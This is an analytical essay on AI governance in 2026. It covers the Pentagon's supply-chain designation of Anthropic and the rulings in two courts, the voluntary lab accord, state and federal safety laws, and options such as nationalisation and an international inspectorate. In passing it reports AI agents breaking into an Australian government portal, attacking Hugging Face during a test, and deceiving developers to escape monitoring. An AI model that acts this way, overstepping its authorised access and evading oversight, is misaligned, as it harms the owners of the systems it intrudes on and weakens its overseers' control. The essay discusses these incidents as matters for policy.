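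But the department kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explain how the laws and the rulings differ.

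| | District court in California | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
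| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No; it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
| What the ruling leaves in place | No ban across the government, and no ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | The department may remove Claude and stop contractors using it in their work for the department |

In California, Lin had already blocked the measures provisionally in March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude". Michael called that decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. Lin made the block permanent in August but stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

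The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered it, and contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He and his colleague Neomi Rao had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they worried about the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down during an operation, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to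 block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

That worry is reasonable, but it concerns limits trained into the model, while the department's demand was about limits in the contract. If a commander breaks a contract clause, the operation goes ahead and lawyers argue about it afterwards, whereas the operation may fail if Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse the task. The majority relied on trained limits, since Anthropic does train restrictions into its models and Claude had refused some government requests. The California district court noted that the government still feared hidden changes to the model whatever its contract said, so Anthropic could not have removed the supposed risk by signing. It also noted that the department tests every new version of Claude before using it.

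In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. In her view, the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading would keep sabotage separate from open disagreement, while the majority's could apply to any supplier that builds a safety limit into its product and tells the customer about it.

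Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and thinks it will probably hear this one. No decision is publicly known as of early December.

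### What OpenAI and others did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. Altman said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, and that the department's laws and policies already reflected both principles. He also said that the government should not treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. The online news outlet The Information published the memo, and the California district court quotes it.

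If OpenAI's limits only restated existing law, it had accepted the government's terms, and the limits added no protection beyond what "all lawful uses" already gave it. If they went further than the law, the department had agreed to roughly the same limits it punished Anthropic for requesting. In either case, OpenAI's quick agreement weakened Anthropic's negotiating position, whatever Altman said in Anthropic's defence.

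Many people who build rival models sided with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court, in their personal capacities, and so did Dean Ball, four months before he joined OpenAI. Several technology trade associations also supported Anthropic, and Microsoft backed it in the California case. These companies had a commercial interest in the outcome because the government could treat them the same way. But they also stood to gain customers if Anthropic lost, so this support is better evidence of alarm than Anthropic's own complaints.

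### Freedom to refuse, or a private veto

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei himself told Anderson Cooper that no one elected him, which supports the point. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid the military to do something, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier added its own conditions, what a soldier could lawfully do would also depend on whose software she had.

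Thayer (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government "and decline its business", but he objects when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on, because commanders can't then be sure what the product will do. Thayer works for a think tank allied with Trump and filed a brief for the government, but a commander of any party could share his concern.

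The argument is weaker when it assumes that the meaning of "lawful" is settled. The department interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and years may pass before a court reviews its interpretation. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military very little, and the dispute was mainly about who decides. But the department's rules on autonomous weapons are its own policy, which a later secretary could rewrite.

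Anthropic's principle is that nobody has to sell for a purpose they think wrong, even a lawful one. The drug maker Pfizer acted on the same principle in 2016, when it imposed controls to stop American states from using its products in executions, although the death penalty was lawful there. The principle is most persuasive where the law has not caught up with new technology. A company that refuses to help with something Congress has debated and approved is resisting a democratic decision, but Congress has never approved using a model to track millions of people through purchased data. However, a company could make this argument about almost anything new.

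Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is easier to defend. A lab that says its model can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is stating its product's limits, much as a tyre maker does when it gives a maximum speed, and neither is making policy. The military may disagree and run its own tests, but it can't reasonably expect the lab to vouch for a use the lab has no confidence in.

A company's refusal becomes a veto when a government can't carry out a lawful policy without the company's consent. By that test, Anthropic's refusal was close to ordinary freedom of contract. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and one of them reached a deal with the department the same day. The department lost a supplier it liked but didn't have to give up any policy. It could have ended the contract, and Lin and Anthropic both accepted its right to do so.

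Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting favours the government. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Officers can plan around a fixed limit or choose another tool, but an exception that requires a call involves a company executive in a military decision, perhaps with minutes to spare. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but a strict rule would have given it less influence over operations.

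Suppose that only one lab's model could detect an attack on the power grid early enough to stop it, and the lab refused to sell to the military. Its founders would be deciding how well the country could defend itself, whatever voters wanted. This is plausible, since few models can match Claude Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, and White House officials were discussing that model with Anthropic in April, weeks after the designation. A government would then have a much better case for compelling the company to supply it, under a law that sets conditions, guarantees a fair price and allows an appeal, than for blacklisting the company, which would exclude the one supplier it needed. As Lin pointed out, Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential and the other treated it as a danger.

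A sole supplier's refusal can also protect people. If only one model could monitor a whole population, its maker's objection might be the last thing stopping a government from using it that way. Neither the lab nor the department should settle such a question alone, and a legislature would have to authorise or forbid the use.

Several suppliers can have as much influence as a sole supplier if they all refuse. By 2016 so many drug companies had imposed controls like Pfizer's that some states postponed executions or looked for other methods. The labs' planned standards body could have a similar effect if it adopted Anthropic's two limits for all its members. Hegseth's rule that every AI contract must allow any lawful use works against such limits, because a lab that objects to a lawful use would have to give up the contract.

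### When labs ask for limits and the government declines

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, which Altman and Nadella supported but Trump rejected. On 29 September, Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for about 20 executives and investors, where he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord.

*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the accord encourages each company to adopt internal controls during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Zuckerberg said that this committee is the company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Trump's side called the accord "morally binding", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for breaking it but didn't say what they would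 be.

If an outside auditor found that Meta's agents could escape from a test, the accord would require her only to tell the directors, most of whom depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats. A careful board could do a lot with her report, and an outside auditor is better than none, but the accord provides no further step if the board chooses not to act.

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. These agencies can enforce hacking laws against the labs, but prosecutors usually act only after the harm is done. Trump also floated a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but did not state its members, timetable or powers. The same day, he signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Görgen found nothing about risk in the order.

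A defender of the president could call this consistent, since voters elected him and deciding not to regulate is also a decision. The labs had no more right to the law they wanted in September than Anthropic had to the contract it wanted in February. That is true, but the two refusals had different effects. In February the government used nearly every power it had against a company that limited what the state could do, while in September it used none of them to limit what companies could do to the public and left much of the judgement to the same unelected executives.

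Because the government did not act, the cautious labs had no way to bind the others. Any lab could still slow down on its own, and OpenAI had paused much of its work that month. The cautious labs could also go to Congress, and Hegseth's supporters could fairly recommend the same to a lab that dislikes the surveillance laws. The day before the lunch, Amodei gave John Thune, the Senate majority leader, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks.

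### Countries that host no leading lab

Neither Trump nor the executives at the lunch were accountable to Australians, though an OpenAI agent had broken into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the government through a public mailbox on 10 September. Days later, OpenAI published its protocol for reporting incidents alongside a list of incidents that left this one out.

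A parliamentary hearing considered the breach on 6 October. Parliamentarians can press a company at a hearing to explain itself in public, but they have little power to penalise one whose managers and computers are abroad. The regulator in the Australian government's November plan would have more power to do so, but only over companies that want to do business in Australia.

Altman and Amodei took their concerns to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Council can adopt measures that bind every member state, which no single government can do. But the United States and China, where most of the leading labs are based, can each veto a resolution. An executive may brief the Council sincerely while knowing that it is unlikely to regulate his company against his own government's wishes.

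Görgen, a Brazilian writer on digital policy, complains that the labs asked for rules at the Council while designing their own body in private, and that governments of the global South could only watch. His complaint about the labs is a little unfair, because a lab can want binding rules and still prepare for their absence. He also writes that authority over the models went to the labs, but the accord gave them no new right to decide and left them with the power they already had.

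His second charge is harder to answer. Some African, Asian and Latin American states always hold elected seats on the Council, but in September they were there to hear a briefing and had no rules to vote on. The main division seems to be between the few states that host a leading lab and all the rest, since even Australia, a rich American ally, heard about a breach of its own systems weeks late. Poorer countries are in a still weaker position. The European Union can make companies follow its rules if they want to sell to its 450 million people. If a small country blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI would hardly notice the loss, and the country's own students and businesses would suffer most.

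## What arrangements could replace the labs' own discretion?

Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, an American lab's board still makes the final decision about a dangerous model. A legislature could give that decision to a court, a regulator or a government department, and several governments could jointly give it to an international body.

The smallest change would be to put a public agency above the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed a body of this kind with the industry, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The agency would approve the body's rules and hear appeals, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reports that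 Meta and Nvidia oppose the labs' plan because they think it would shield the three largest labs from smaller competitors. A public agency could strike out a rule that only kept newcomers out. But the labs would still draft the rules, whereas under Ball's plan licensed overseers would draft them.

### What the law already requires

Laws in California, New York and Illinois bind large developers whether or not they join a voluntary scheme. California's SB 53 makes major AI companies publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers (Nolan 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Both SB 53 and SB 315 define a "catastrophic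 risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Illinois gives labs 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days. From 2028 Illinois will also make each large developer hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and send it to the state's attorney general. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes between July and September 2026, so the published audit will probably worry a lab more than the fine. But the auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework, so a lab with a lenient framework could pass.

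None of the three states requires a lab to get permission before it releases a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, and that the ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. That may be why OpenAI and Anthropic support all three laws. The laws still have effects beyond those states, because a lab is unlikely to keep different safety procedures for different states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together already amount to a national standard.

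Illinois will need qualified auditors by 2028, and California has begun to create a supply. According to CIO Dive, California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813, which covers organisations that assess AI models. The SB 813 scheme is voluntary and a state agency is in charge of it, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have created a dedicated commission to write the standards. Labs can ignore the voluntary scheme, but that may become harder once their competitors have certificates.

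Apart from China, the European Union has the strongest powers of any government that has written rules specifically for these models. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test such a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its current rate of revenue. The Commission's decisions are final unless the EU's courts overturn them.

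The Act's main weakness is that it applies mostly to models that companies offer in Europe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a lab can run such a test on a model it has never sold to anybody. The Commission's defenders can say that a lab with European customers will listen to it about internal work too, even where it has no legal power.

### The two labs' plans for a federal law

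Congress has passed nothing comparable, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed what it should pass. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, argues that how society manages the risks should be decided by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". Anthropic (2026) published its own framework eight days later. In October, Anthropic also circulated a draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relay Politico's account.

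| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered? | Developers of the most capable models; no figure given | Developers that train with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Frontier developers |
| Who tests the models? | The government's testing centre, CAISI, before release; private auditors check compliance yearly | The developer and an independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | The developer and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom it may pay |
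| Who can block a release? | Nobody but the developer | A government agency, either directly or by going to court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what grounds? | | Missing or poor evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage |
| What happens to state law? | Congress overrides it on the same risks once the federal system is in place | Congress overrides it only where a rigorous federal law takes over the same job | The bill overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

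OpenAI would therefore let the government examine a model but not block its release. If CAISI found that a new model could shut down hospitals, OpenAI would have to publish the finding and its response, and could then release the model. OpenAI could also release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, even if CAISI was late because it had too few staff. Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the test would bind labs only as far as CAISI could keep up with them.

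The deadline has a reasonable purpose, since without it an underfunded agency could delay a harmless product for a year. Few companies would want to release a model the week after the government reported that it was dangerous, though a lab that thought itself a month ahead of its rivals might accept the embarrassment. OpenAI also accepts that labs should remain liable for severe harm. But Khan points out that the blueprint states this liability only as a principle, although it is what would give the other duties consequences.

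Khan is also concerned about timing. There are no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks that OpenAI wants CAISI to assess, such as loss of control, and developing them could take years, while Congress can override state laws with one sentence in a bill. OpenAI wants the override only once the federal system is in place, and writing that condition into the law would avoid a gap in oversight. If Congress instead passed the override and the federal system together without that condition, Illinois's annual audits could end before CAISI was ready to examine anything.

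OpenAI's plan suits the company because it would still decide whether to release its models, would help CAISI develop its tests, and would deal with a single set of rules. The blueprint's narrow definition of safety leaves out fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Khan calls this definition both defensible and convenient.

Anthropic's June framework would leave the labs less discretion. An agency could forbid a developer to release further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use. Anthropic expects labs to look for lenient evaluators, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random. It also suggests several possible limits on the agency, such as requiring it to sue instead of acting alone, or barring it from relying on its own view of a model's risk.

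The October draft bill includes the more restrictive options. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Anthropic can answer that California and Illinois use the same thresholds, but those states use them to determine which risks a lab must plan for and report. Because the draft would use them to determine when anyone could stop a model, a high threshold would do more damage there.

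The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the number 50. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives a trained biologist most of what he would need to make a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of a biologist who plans to use it. A judge could reasonably decide that the danger is grave but not imminent. By the time there was evidence of a plot, the model would already be on sale. The June framework required only a "significant risk", which fits this case much better.

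The draft would also forbid any other federal department to suspend a model. This would suit Anthropic in particular. The company lost access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of American export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. After its treatment by the Pentagon in February, Anthropic can fairly argue that officials should have to convince a judge. The public would lose little from that step, since the judge could still grant an emergency order quickly, but it would lose more if the legal test were so strict that dangerous models rarely met it.

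In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law, so the draft's treatment of state law fits that position only if the draft is strong. It is strong on some points. For example, Huxiu reports that it would require labs to undergo an independent safety evaluation at least twice a year, whereas Illinois requires a yearly compliance audit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs have offered, but weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act.

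Two members of the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced that bill in the summer. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a safety incident in nearly the same words as Anthropic's framework, including a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. So Congress and the labs increasingly agree on what could go wrong, and disagree mainly over who may intervene.

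### Permission before release

A stricter law would make labs wait for approval, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025. Developers would have to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department before releasing them and would be fined $1 million for each day they ignored the rule, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025). The department would make the final decision. Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

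His objection has some force, because officials will be blamed if they approve a dangerous model, while few people will notice if they delay a useful product. A government could also use approval to reward labs that please it. If approval had been required, an administration that had just blacklisted Anthropic would have decided whether the company could release its next model. Supporters can reply that drug and aircraft regulators face the same temptations, and that published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal reduce them. Those safeguards work less well for frontier AI, because nobody can yet write precise criteria for risks such as loss of control.

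### A public utility

Governments have long regulated electricity, water and telephone companies by requiring them to serve everyone on fair terms and limiting what they charge. A commission hears complaints and sets prices, and its decisions are final unless a court overturns them. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed applying this body of law to AI, including the chips and cloud computing that the labs depend on.

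A duty of access would help the hospital engineer who wants to use Astra's full abilities to test her own systems. OpenAI would have to publish its criteria, apply them equally and give her reasons if it refused her, and she could complain to the commission. The duty need not rule out restricted release. Although a utility is supposed to serve all comers, an electricity company may refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring, and OpenAI could likewise refuse a customer who failed a reasonable security check. The commission would need people who understood hacking, and it would have to decide within days to be of much help.

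Price control fits much less well. A commission usually calculates the total revenue a company may collect in a year as

*R* = *C* + *r* × *B*,

where *C* is the company's running costs, including the year's wear on its equipment, *B* is the value of what it has invested and not yet recovered, and *r* is the return the commission considers fair. A water company with $150 million in costs, $1 billion worth of pipes and a permitted return of 7% could collect $220 million. The method works because pipes last for decades and water doesn't change.

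A lab might spend $10 billion on training a model. If the commission spread that cost over five years and customers left for a better model after one, the lab would have recovered only $2 billion. If the commission allowed only one year, that year's customers would pay the full $10 billion. A price review can take most of a year, so the commission could set the price of a model that the lab had already retired.

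The formula also rewards companies for investing more than they need to, because the permitted profit grows with *B*, a problem Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. It would give labs another reason to build data centres at a time when several of their leaders say they want to slow down. And most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so high prices are not the public's main complaint.

Supporters can answer most of these objections by keeping the duty to provide access and dropping the price control. They could also regulate computing power rather than the models. A duty to serve rival labs on equal terms would stop Amazon or Google from denying Anthropic computing power, and data centres change much more slowly than models do.

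### State ownership

A utility commission can order a company to treat its customers fairly, but the company still decides what to build. If the state owned the labs, officials would decide that too. The American government could buy a controlling share of each lab or take the companies by law. The Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation either way, which for Anthropic alone could come to about $1.5 trillion. The government would get the models and the data centres, but the researchers could resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

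*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that oligarchs can't be trusted with what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. Ackerman is appalled that people keep building a technology they think might end humanity, and cites Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He writes that most people can't see inside the labs, so they can only wonder whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud.

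Ackerman exaggerates when he says Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. The draft's threshold sets when the government may block a model in advance, and a company whose model killed 20 people could still face lawsuits. His point about visibility is better, but it supports inspection more than state ownership. States keep their weapons programmes secret, and the public might learn less about a government laboratory than investors learned from Anthropic's prospectus.

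Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would be running a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected fear of China to push the labs into a joint effort with the state, much as defence contractors already work with the Pentagon, rather than soldiers seizing them. He thought that no start-up could protect the technology from spies, and that a government with courts, elections and a chain of command was a better owner than a chief executive whom nobody could check.

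His dates have not yet passed, but by December 2026 there was little sign of such a project. The government had interrupted access to two Anthropic models and set up a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, the task force is working on rules for reporting hacks and rogue models, which is far short of building AI models itself.

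The main objection to nationalisation is that the state already has a monopoly on the lawful use of force, and owning the labs would also give it control of the most powerful technology. When the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without limits on surveillance, Anthropic could refuse and go to court. If the government had owned Claude, an official could have removed the limits, a civil servant who objected could have lost her job, and the public might never have heard about it.

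Aschenbrenner's side can point out that the United States has owned nuclear weapons since 1945 without using them to rule its own people. But nuclear weapons can't read a population's messages or replace its police, and AI could be very good at both. A government that owned such AI would no longer need much cooperation from its citizens, which is the danger Ball described. Even so, The Harvard Salient reports that in his October lecture Ball raised nationalisation as a possible response if machines began to displace people from control. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he feared that bans would drive the work underground. Nationalisation would leave foreign users worse off in one respect, since an American government lab would have even less reason than a company to care what they wanted.

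### An inspectorate or a joint laboratory

An international body could give those users' governments some say. The usual template for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and they declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors measure the material, seal it and watch it with cameras. If any is missing, the agency's board of 35 countries can report it to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate would count chips, monitor large data centres and test models once they reached an agreed level of capability.

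The nuclear comparison also shows what could go wrong. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied in hours, so inspectors might arrive too late to protect them. The first five countries to have nuclear weapons were also allowed to keep them, and a similar exemption for the United States and China would make an AI agreement nearly worthless. Even if the agreement covered them, both countries could veto any Security Council action against them for breaking it.

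One reply is that those two countries could make a deal directly. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the two countries agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* introduces the scenario. Such a deal would delay useful inventions along with dangerous ones, and each side would have to let the other's inspectors near its secrets. Still, each has a strong interest in the other not losing control of a superintelligent system, which gives both a reason to comply even without trust.

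Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies instead. Its members would coordinate their safety rules, share chips with one another and deny them to other countries, which could join once they met the coalition's standards. This plan is easier to start because China doesn't have to agree to it. But trying to hold China back could make it less willing to admit inspectors later.

A joint laboratory would go further than an inspectorate by doing the research itself. Hassabis's model is CERN, which belongs to its member countries and gives each of them one vote on its council. A CERN for AI would let countries that host no leading lab help decide what to build, and its scientists wouldn't have to hurry to beat a competitor. But CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars work for military purposes. A laboratory for superintelligence could hardly publish everything,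 and its members' armed forces would badly want what it made. The members would have to settle questions about secrecy and weapons that CERN was designed to avoid.

### Altman's three routes

At a staff meeting in mid-October 2026, Altman compared an inspectorate with a merger of the labs and added a third possibility, that one lab becomes strong enough to stop the rest. Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported this in The Information on 19 October. According to Huxiu's summary, they relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, so the details are less certain than those in OpenAI's published texts.

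Altman reportedly favoured the inspectorate, as he had in 2023. According to Infobae, the inspectorate would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing power the world used. Under the merger, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, the main labs would combine, or channel their most advanced research through one institution, which would supply models to the participating countries. Under the last route, which he called the "Eliezer plan" after the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company would build AI that improves itself, become overwhelmingly rich and cut its rivals off from chips. Altman described this as "melt everyone else's GPUs" and told staff, "Obviously I think that one's terrible."

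The nicknames are a little unfair. Hassabis's more recent plan is the American standards body. Labs could at first submit models to it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 about burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to illustrate how drastic an act might be needed to stop dangerous projects. He said he was not recommending it.

Suppose OpenAI found that its next model could design its own successor. With an inspectorate, OpenAI would remain a company, and outsiders would examine the model and perhaps order OpenAI to wait. The inspectorate's effectiveness would depend on its powers, and Huxiu notes that the reports don't make clear whether Altman's inspectors could enter a lab, see an unreleased model or delay it. After a merger, a council of governments or former rivals would decide, and it could take its time because nobody else would be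 close behind. But no competing lab would be left to notice its mistakes or offer users an alternative. Under the third arrangement, OpenAI would decide for everybody. Even if it chose well, people would have no way to contest the choice, which Pettit would call domination.

An inspectorate needs a treaty, and a merger needs the consent of governments, shareholders and competing founders. One lab could take the third route without anybody's agreement, by getting far enough ahead while the others were still negotiating. Altman told staff that he would not give up OpenAI's competitive position in the meantime, so he could help to bring about this outcome even though he thinks it terrible. Every other leading lab could likewise refuse to give up its position.

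He reportedly wants OpenAI to decide within a year which route to promote. In the proposal he published on 30 November, six weeks after the meeting, he asked developers to agree on limits among themselves and did not include an inspectorate.
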